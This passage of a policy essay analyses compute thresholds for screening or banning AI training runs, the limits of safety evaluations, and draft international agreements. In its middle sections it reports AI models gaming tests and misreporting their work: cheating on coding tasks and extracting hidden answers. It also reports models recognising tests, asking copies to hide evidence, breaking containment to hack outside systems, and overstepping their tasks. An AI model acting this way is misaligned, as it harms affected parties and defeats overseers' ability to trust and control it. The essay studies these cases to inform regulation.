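Scrutiny therefore has to flag dangerous runs more often than harmless ones, by a large enough margin to justify its cost. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 9.9, or 6.9. Scrutiny would be worthwhile at the single line even if it cost nearly 70 times as much as assumed, though the band would then be very narrow.

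With a sensitivity of 0.1, the margin disappears. Scrutiny then flags a tenth of dangerous runs and a tenth of harmless ones, so a bad result gives no information about whether the run is dangerous. At the single line, scrutiny has a cost of 10.0, slightly more than allowing or forbidding the run outright. The formulas put the lower line at 1.09%, above the upper line at 0.98%, so scrutiny never has the lowest cost, whatever the chance of danger. The regulator is back to a single threshold of 0.99%.

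| Sensitivity (d) | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no middle band | no middle band |
| 0.2 | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.22% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.14% | 4.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.12% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 47% |

Once scrutiny works at all, improving it barely changes the threshold at which it should begin, but greatly raises the threshold for a ban. Raising sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the share of dangerous runs that scrutiny misses from a fifth to a twentieth, and the ban threshold rises from 4.3% to 15%. Doubts about testing are therefore a much stronger reason to lower the ban threshold than to change the screening threshold.

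Sensitivity, d, counts only the dangerous models that scrutiny identifies in time to prevent the harm. If tests recognised 80% of dangerous models, but a quarter of those had done their damage before anyone could act, d would be 0.6 and the upper line would fall to 2.2%. If seven in eight had done so, d would be 0.1 and the middle band would vanish, even though the tests were as good as before. People who make the precautionary argument expect a dangerous model to act as soon as it runs, which implies that d is close to zero however good the evaluations are. Estimating d in practice requires evidence about tests, security and response times.

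Kaplow stresses that the value of sending a case on to a later stage depends on how that stage will decide it, so the regulator's strictness after the tests also matters. If officials blocked half of the harmless runs they examined, without catching any more dangerous ones, f would be 0.5. The lower line would rise to 0.63% and the upper one would fall to 2.4%, so the band would shrink and there would be less point in examining runs.

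The band may be wider than the formulas suggest, because they assume scrutiny has one fixed pass mark. Many medical tests return a number rather than a yes or no, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. Evaluations of AI models also produce scores. A regulator could set a strict pass mark for runs near the upper line and a more lenient one for runs near the lower line, which would make scrutiny worthwhile for some runs just outside the band.

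The analysis so far assumes that a ban works perfectly. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the medical thresholds to treatments that sometimes fail. The equivalent here is a developer who carries out a forbidden run in secret. If a ban stopped only 90% of dangerous runs, forbidding would carry an extra expected loss of 0.1pM, and the upper line would rise from 4.3% to 8.2%. But a developer willing to break a ban would probably hide from scrutiny as well. If the same 10% escaped both, d would fall to 0.72 and the upper line would be 4.7%, close to the original 4.3%. Evasion is therefore a strong argument for scrutiny over a ban only if developers are more willing to be examined than to be stopped.

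### From a chance of danger to a compute threshold

A rule can't refer to p, the chance that a training run is dangerous, because nobody can measure it for a planned run. To turn the cutoffs for p into compute thresholds, a regulator needs to estimate how p rises with training compute.

One simple assumption is that uncertainty about the compute level at which a run becomes dangerous follows a bell curve, measured in orders of magnitude and centered on 10^27 FLOP. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, there is about a two-in-three chance that the level lies between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. The chance that a given run is dangerous is the share of the curve below that run's compute, which is 50% at 10^27 FLOP, 16% at 10^26 and 2.3% at 10^25.

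The spread covers both uncertainty about the average level and differences between developers. The two have the same effect on p for a regulator that knows only a run's compute.

Under this assumption, p reaches 0.14% at about 10^24.0 FLOP, the screening threshold, and 4.3% at about 10^25.3 (2 × 10^25) FLOP, the prohibition threshold. The table adds results for a spread of two orders of magnitude and for a case in which a miss costs the same as a wrongly blocked run (M = B = 10). The other values stay the same. In the equal-cost case, the lower line is 12%, the single line 50% and the upper line 81%.

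| Costs | Spread (orders of magnitude) | Screening threshold | Single threshold without scrutiny | Prohibition threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1,000, B = 10 | 1 | 10^24.0 | 10^24.7 | 10^25.3 |
| M = 1,000, B = 10 | 2 | 10^21.0 | 10^22.3 | 10^23.6 |
| M = 10, B = 10 | 1 | 10^25.8 | 10^27.0 | 10^27.9 |
| M = 10, B = 10 | 2 | 10^24.7 | 10^27.0 | 10^28.7 |

When a miss is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful block, doubling the spread lowers the screening threshold by three orders of magnitude and the prohibition threshold by almost two. When the two mistakes are equally bad, doubling the spread lowers the screening threshold and raises the prohibition threshold.

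More uncertainty moves every estimate of the chance of danger towards 50%. With a spread of one order of magnitude, a run of 10^25 FLOP has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous and belongs in the middle band. With a spread of two, the chance is 16%, and the regulator should forbid the run. Far above the centre, more uncertainty lowers the chance. A run of 10^29 FLOP is 98% likely to be dangerous with the smaller spread and 84% likely with the larger one.

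More uncertainty therefore raises the ban only if the upper line lies above even odds of danger. If the line lies below 50%, more uncertainty lowers the ban. The formula for the upper line exceeds one half when

(1 − f)B > (1 − d)M + 2s

With M = 1,000 and the other values unchanged, scrutiny would have to catch more than 99.1% of dangerous runs in time. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the harm from a miss could be at most 44 units, or 4.4 times the harm from blocking a harmless run. Someone who thinks that tests are good and that the worst outcome is a serious but ordinary accident could reasonably accept these conditions, but someone worried about human extinction could accept them only if scrutiny were almost perfect.

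This weakens the argument that a ban should start high because compute is a poor measure. A ban should always start higher than scrutiny, if scrutiny is worth having at all, but when misses are much worse than false alarms, a cruder measure lowers the ban threshold. The case for a low screening threshold holds up better. As long as a miss is at least as bad as a wrongful block, scrutiny should start at less than even odds of danger, so more uncertainty always lowers the screening threshold.

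The specific powers of ten deserve little weight. Moving the centre of the curve to 10^28 FLOP would raise every threshold in the table tenfold. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the centre and all the thresholds would fall by a factor of three each year. Some of the results are close to thresholds in existing laws and draft agreements, but this is a coincidence of the values chosen.

The screening threshold also depends on the tail of the curve, which nobody can estimate well. A lower line of 0.14% lies three standard deviations below the centre. When the spread is one order of magnitude, replacing the bell curve with a logistic curve, which has a similar shape but slightly fatter tails, lowers the screening threshold from 10^24.0 to 10^23.4 FLOP. The prohibition threshold stays at 10^25.3. Given the centre and how bad each kind of mistake is, a regulator could be fairly confident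 in its prohibition threshold and still get the screening threshold wrong by a factor of four.

The record of safe past runs also affects where the thresholds should be. If every model became dangerous at the same amount of compute, Grok 4, the largest run known to be safe, would rule out any level below about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Updating the curve with a spread of one would then narrow the middle band to between 5.0 × 10^26 and just under 6 × 10^26 FLOP. But no such fixed amount exists, so a new run of 10^25 FLOP still has some chance of being dangerous. How far the thresholds should rise in response to the record depends on how much of the spread comes from uncertainty about the dangerous level and how much from differences between developers.

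### What the sums leave out

In the model, the same runs arrive whatever the regulator does, but real developers would react. *Deterrence in Merger Review* models companies that decide at each stage whether to continue with a merger that the authorities might challenge. It predicts that stricter American policies will deter more good mergers than bad ones. Kaplow notes that drug approval similarly discourages research on some beneficial drugs as well as some dangerous or useless ones, and that the calculation should include these effects too.

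If scrutiny led a tenth of harmless developers to give up their runs before anyone examined them, the expected loss from scrutiny at a 1% chance of danger would rise from 3.1 to about 4.0. That is still far below the loss from allowing or forbidding every run. If careful developers dropped out and reckless ones stayed, the remaining runs would also be more dangerous on average than we would expect from their compute. And a developer that cut its run's compute to just below the prohibition threshold would face only scrutiny, though its model would be almost as dangerous as before.

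Two tests may also fail on the same models. If each catches 80% of dangerous models and their failures are independent, only 4% get past both. Sensitivity is then 0.96, and the upper line rises to 18%, assuming the combined false-alarm rate stays at 10%. If both tests fail on the same models, the second adds nothing and the line stays at 4.3%. Shared failures are plausible because a new training method that gives a model an unexpected ability could defeat every test designed for older methods. A dozen dangerous models could then get through at once. The calculation would count these as twelve separate misses, but twelve attacks in one month could do much more than twelve times the damage of one if they overwhelmed the people responding.

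The hardest omission concerns M and B, which have to be in the same units. Doctors already have trouble with this. de Rooij and colleagues report that the calculated single cut-off for treating tuberculosis is about 2% to 3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation in the review is that clinicians give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to one caused by the disease. A government might similarly give more weight to the harm it causes by forbidding useful research than to the harm it fails to prevent. If it counted each wrongly blocked run three times, the upper line would rise from 4.3% to 12%.

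Extinction creates the opposite problem, because the model gives no basis for limiting M. When the spread is one order of magnitude, making M a thousand times larger lowers the prohibition threshold from 10^25.3 to about 10^23.1 FLOP. If M has no upper limit, the threshold falls to zero and the regulator should forbid every run with any chance of danger, including one on a handful of chips, which few people would accept.

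A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A company might collect most of the profit from a run while people in other countries, who had no say in it, shared the risk. In a Jotwell review of Kaplow's article, the law professor Allan Erbsen points out that the article's calculation counts only deterrence, the discouragement of harmless acts, and the cost of the legal process, not procedural justice. A developer refused permission might want a hearing and reasons even if neither would change the decision, but the model counts such a hearing only as a cost.

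## Whether scrutiny can catch what the screening threshold flags

A screening threshold only gives a regulator a list of models and training runs to examine. The compute level at which a ban could start depends largely on what share of the dangerous ones this scrutiny catches. That share falls if tests come too late or testers have too many models to examine.

### Before, during and after training

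Before training, a regulator can ask for a forecast based on smaller runs, but that gives little idea of what the model will be able to do. A security review is more conclusive, because the chips, the buildings and the staff with access already exist. OpenAI describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. A regulator could ask to see such measures before a run begins, which is not too late because the model has not yet done any harm.

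The developer can test checkpoints during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that company policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions for halting development. Testing a checkpoint comes too late if a thief has already copied an earlier one, or if the model has already used its tools during reinforcement learning to break into someone else's computers.

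A developer can pause partway through development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems in July. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls and restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. OpenAI made this decision itself, and a regulator with the same power would need to learn about the problem just as quickly. A pause also depends on a working shutdown mechanism. On 20 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

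After training, outsiders can test the finished model, and auditors can check whether the developer followed its own rules. The developer can also compile its evidence into a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a developer's explanation of why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. These checks can prevent harm from a public release, but not from the company's own use of the model in the weeks before. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the main risk assessment covers models deployed externally, and internal ones only in some cases. For Astra, the company added an evaluation of the model's behaviour that could block internal use. This addresses part of the problem, but the model still has to run to be evaluated.

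Test results can go out of date even when a model's parameters don't change. *Beyond Training* describes how scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory, can turn a model with modest abilities into a powerful agent. The developer can retest such a model and withdraw it, unless the parameters are already public.

### One model, three scores

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day. From the results, it calculated a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance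 of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the tasks forbade. In one case, it extracted hidden material that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
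| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

Each rule has some merit. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may be able to, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success overstates the model's skill at ordinary programming, although finding and exploiting a fault is what an attacker would want from it. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, though it sounds neutral. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

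If a regulator had drawn a line at 40 hours, one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual rule and failed under the other two. The regulator would have had to choose a rule before knowing which was right. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores and the long-term trend, which suggested abilities not much beyond those of existing models. This judgment seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied those scores, and evaluators cannot predict a sudden jump from a trend.

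The assessment was also less independent than a statutory audit would be. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

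### Models that recognise a test

A model can also do well on a safety test because it recognises the test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This result comes from one run of one model, and awareness matters only if it changes the model's behaviour.

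A simple calculation suggests that a rise in test awareness from 2% to 20.6% would not by itself have ruined a test for rule-breaking, but a much larger rise would. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 2% of the time, testers will measure a rate of 9.8%. At 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%, which is still close enough to 10% to alarm them. At 90%, they would measure only 1% and might well approve the model.

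METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment too. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR still found the incidents mildly reassuring, because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR therefore expects that the company would also have noticed something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power.

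This argument works only while models misbehave openly. METR says it might worry more about a future model that broke far fewer rules, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or hides its violations, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A regulator that examined only the finished model would see the same clean record in either case.

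### Tests that changed a decision

Some evaluations have led companies to hold back a model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra then got a perfect score on a public test, but OpenAI feared the model might have seen the material during training, so it built a new test from 20 software flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating, and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

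The rating came 25 days after the suspicion, and until then OpenAI relied on the kind of removable precautions that Heim and Koessler favour.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a clearer case. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often when a task became hard. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the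 previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI gave up a product launch over these results, so it presumably believed them. Four weeks earlier it had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the most reliable at keeping to its instructions and limits. A regulator that had approved Astra on that basis could not have assumed that the next version would be at least as safe. A compute threshold would not have helped distinguish the two versions.

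These cases don't show what share of dangerous models scrutiny catches. Estimating that share would require knowing how many dangerous models passed their tests, and such models come to light only if they later do harm. No one can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed its users or was a false alarm. The company that built the model also ran the tests and made the decision, and a developer with less money or tighter deadlines might have gone ahead.

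### Harm done during the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* in Transformer. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests it misconfigured. Fladgate reports that Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures by the end of September.

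Government testers have had the same problem. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, summarises an incident report by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's main body for testing AI models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in AISI's hacking evaluations took 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, including an attempt to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the network and contained the incident in about an hour.

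Part of this risk is hard to avoid. To find the limits of what a model can do, testers often switch off the safeguards that would protect the public, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol's filters for hacking. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the evaluation created a danger that ordinary use did not. The downsides of scrutinising a run, which the previous section counted mostly in money, should therefore include the chance that the test itself does harm.

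Better isolation can reduce that chance. After the July attack, OpenAI also built a simulated environment with decoy targets to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems when their assigned task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. Astra may be better behaved or better at recognising decoys, and OpenAI's figures alone are not enough to tell which.

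Some harm also stays hidden for a long time. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and the public first heard of it from the prime minister on 23 September. A monthly or quarterly review of incidents would help people learn from such events, but it couldn't stop one.

### How many models a regulator would have to examine

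Nobody has a reliable count of the models above the legal thresholds today. The newest entries on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP date from mid-2025, and only two models on it, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the numbers up to 2028. They projected how much computing power the world would use for AI, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the results.

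| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a similar number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP, about 30 by the start of 2027. Its alternative scenarios run from 10 to 80, and its central projection for 2030 is 235.

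Both forecasts are from spring 2025 and extrapolate earlier trends. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within Kumar and Manning's ranges, but they had fitted their method to data from those same years, so this was an easy test. The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP may turn out too high. If Anthropic is right that most of its 2026 models took less than that, one of the largest developers is adding few models to the count.

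Both forecasts are probably too low for lower thresholds, because they rely on a database of notable models that leaves out many small ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but counted only 156 of them as notable.

### Who would examine them

AISI can work quickly. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, notes that it published detailed test results within six days of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. To attract experts, it pays technical staff double the usual civil service salary, and it has a faster process for approving new posts. But Farrell points out that Britain's response lacked the power to enforce.

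The European Commission's AI Office has that power but has had more trouble with staffing. In April 2026 its technology specialists were on contracts renewable each year, for up to six years in total. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant, although applications had opened in late 2024. In the United States, the head of CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, resigned in July after three months.

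The AI Office could start using its enforcement powers for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security and could draw on a panel of 60 scientists. Mondaq gives the figure of more than 30 for separate requests about training data and copyright, so the number of safety replies is uncertain.

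### When a lower threshold catches less

A lower threshold leaves evaluators less time for each model. A hypothetical office of 20 evaluators, each working 45 weeks a year, has 900 weeks of expert time a year. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 23 new models will pass 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and about 40 will pass 10^25. The office could spend 39 weeks on each model at the higher threshold and 22 at the lower one. If a threshold of 10^23 brought in 300 models a year, the office would have three weeks for each.

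At an assumed $200,000 a year per evaluator, salaries would cost about $174,000 per model at 10^26 FLOP and $100,000 at 10^25. Computing power, secure facilities and the developer's own work would cost extra. Hiring may be a tighter limit than money, since the office would compete with AI companies for the same few experts.

Lowering the threshold can therefore cause the office to catch fewer dangerous models. Suppose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers 75% of dangerous models and thorough tests identify 80% of those in time, so the office catches 60% overall. A threshold of 10^25 might cover 95%. If the extra work reduced the tests' success rate to 70%, the office would catch about 67%, and the lower threshold would be worth having. If the rate fell to 55%, the office would catch only 52%. The two thresholds catch the same share when the rate falls to about 63%.

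Setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far could keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within one order of magnitude of the largest run, with little change up to 2028. But the threshold would rise whenever someone trained a larger model, even as better methods reduced the compute needed for a dangerous one. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A run five times as large as Grok 4's would raise it to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the rule would then not cover most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, if the company's statement is correct.

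A regulator could instead keep the threshold low and examine only some of the models above it closely. Every developer above the threshold would file a short report, most models would get a quick test, and only those that did well on it would get full tests, which would take experts weeks. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, starts this way, with preliminary evaluations that need few resources. If the quick test picked out 90% of dangerous models and the full tests identified 80% of those, the regulator would catch 72% of the dangerous models it screened. But a model that hid its abilities in the quick test would not get the full tests that might have revealed them.

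## Proposed agreements that combine monitoring with a training ban

Several draft agreements would monitor medium-sized training runs and ban the largest ones, because scrutiny can miss dangerous models. Some set the ban threshold far below the compute used in the largest runs of recent years, and others leave the threshold undecided.

### Frontier and Horizon

*Compute Thresholds*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in July 2023, is one of the earliest proposals to combine monitoring with a training ban. It proposes a "Frontier" threshold, above which inspectors must oversee a run while it is under way, and a "Horizon" threshold, above which a run is forbidden by default, but does not put a number on either. The Alignment Forum's list of posts, *Compute Governance*, credits the post to David A. Dalrymple, who writes as davidad.

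Dalrymple wanted to prevent accidents during training, which he compared to laboratory leaks. State or international inspectors with no ties to the developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points in the run. They would get a fixed share of the run's computing budget for these tests and could pause the run at any time, though the developer could appeal. Below the Frontier threshold, the tests could wait until training had finished, as long as the model's output had not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

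A developer could exceed the Horizon threshold only if a large majority of an international board of experts found its safety measures convincing and every government in the agreement approved. Horizon is formally a licensing threshold, but it could work as a ban in practice. If each government independently had a 95% chance of approving a well-protected run, such a run would have a 90% chance of unanimous approval with two governments, but only a 21% chance with 30.

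### Counting the compute behind a model

Dalrymple's proposal also counts compute unusually broadly. A run's total includes every computation that contributed to it since September 2021, including the training of any earlier model it builds on. In an example from a reply under the post, a developer fine-tunes model X to make Y and then fine-tunes Y to make Z. If X took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Y another 10^24 and Z another 10^23, Z counts as 2.11 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer therefore gains nothing by dividing one large run into several smaller ones.

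The total also includes the compute used to train any model that may have produced some of the training data. If a developer used a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to write training text for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the second model's total would exceed 10^26 FLOP. This would close the loophole for companies that use a large model to improve a small one, as SemiAnalysis claimed Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

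Counting the compute used to train models that generated the training data has a drawback, because the internet now contains a lot of text written by AI models. A laboratory that trained a small model on recent web pages might have to add the compute used to train GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because GPT-4 may have written some of those pages. Developers could avoid the problem by starting from random parameters and using only data that provably existed before September 2021, but the resulting model would have no information about later events. A workable rule would probably have to count only models that the developer deliberately used to generate data.

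*Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, goes further by counting every computation that could have changed a particular answer from a model, including the computation used to produce that answer. This would cover inference, which the existing laws leave out, but the total would differ from one answer to the next.

### A threshold that rises every day

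Both of Dalrymple's thresholds would rise slightly every day, on a schedule fixed in advance. If the schedule doubled them each year, they would rise by about 0.2% a day. He wanted to avoid the shock that might come at the end of a fixed-length pause, when developers could all start much larger runs at once. If someone discovered a more efficient way to train models, the expert board could vote to lower the thresholds through a fast but formal procedure.

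The reductions could easily outweigh the increases. If efficiency tripled in a year while the threshold doubled, developers could train a model that would have required six times the old threshold a year earlier. To limit the growth in permitted capability to what doubling compute alone would bring, the board would have to cut the thresholds by two thirds over the year. Combined with the daily increases, those cuts would leave the thresholds a third lower than at the start of the year. The board would also need to know how fast efficiency was rising, and estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

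Dalrymple left licensing, the tracking of chips and the checking of compute totals to future work.

### MIRI's draft from the bottom up

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 supplies many of these missing mechanisms. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. A technical body would run the agreement, and an Executive Council would oversee it. At first the council would consist of only those two countries, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. A conference version published in 2026 kept the same two main thresholds, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

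Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train a model without telling anyone.

For training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the host country must report the run in advance and show the technical body all the training code and data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or ask for changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, and it can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. It can also test the finished model.

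The lower threshold is a licensing threshold, although MIRI describes it as a level for monitoring, because a run cannot start if the inspectors do nothing. The draft's article on training sets no deadline for them to act. At Heim and Koessler's rate, the chips for a run of 10^22 FLOP cost about $7,000, so even a short wait could cost a small laboratory more than the run. The draft reduces the delay somewhat, since inspectors would already be monitoring the large computing sites continuously. But Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and the draft's threshold is ten times lower, so officials from two rival governments would have to read the code for a great many small projects.

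The draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training includes any further training of a model from before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have published parameters, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them, but governments could prevent large modifications.

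Llama 3.1 405B, for example, could stay in use, but any further training run on it could use at most about 0.3% of its original compute. Post-training for both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 used more compute than the limit allows, so a developer could not repeat either on an old model, at least in a single run. The draft would keep existing general-purpose models close to their present abilities, apart from improvements in how people use them.

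The technical body could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption. Its head could add other activities that he or she considers safe. An exempt run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The body would probably still refuse a developer who wanted to train a more capable general-purpose model, since the agreement is meant to prevent such models.

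### Sixteen chips for two years

The draft agreement would require countries to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists.

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed:

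16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, 10^24 operations take about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 730 days, and 10^22 operations take 7.3 days. The calculation is correct and already assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. It is easy to misread as assuming 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, which gives the same answer. At half speed, 16-bit arithmetic would need four years for 10^24 operations. At 60% of top speed, the upper end of the usual range for language models, 8-bit arithmetic would take about 610 days, so two years is close to the shortest realistic time.

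A small undeclared group of chips could reach the lower threshold within a week, but reaching the ban threshold would take longer than any normal training run, and MIRI thinks somebody might notice a run that long. Larger undeclared groups are a greater worry. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with 10,000 to probably be easy too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI admits that governments probably could not reliably monitor a limit of 16 chips.

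A developer might also try to split a run into parts that each stay below a threshold, or disperse it over many small sites. Dalrymple's counting method deals with splitting if the developer keeps honest records. Scher and colleagues would address dispersal by treating chips that work together over a network as one group, wherever they are, and by restricting research into training across distant sites. They also rely on sales records, intelligence services and whistleblowers. These measures would make evasion slower and riskier, but probably could not rule it out.

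### Why the ban depends on limits on research

In the middle band, developers may use only methods on a list that the technical body maintains. The list covers model designs, training algorithms, and ways of preparing and generating data. If developers can use only methods from before the agreement, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP keeps roughly the same meaning. An unlisted method in the code would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

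However, inspectors would see the code only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and rising efficiency would eventually move dangerous training below that level. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 in 4.2 years. The same drop would take 2.6 years at a sixfold annual gain and 1.7 years at a sixteenfold gain. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train such a model in about a week without asking for permission.

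Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, a training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP using the old methods. They also worry that a very different approach might need so little compute that the thresholds would not restrain it.

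For these reasons, the draft restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop progress towards superintelligence.

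The scheme looks weakest at controlling algorithm research. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs a large building and as much electricity as a small city, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips that no inspector sees. MIRI acknowledges this risk and calls the lower threshold a gamble that secret research would not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train a superintelligence.

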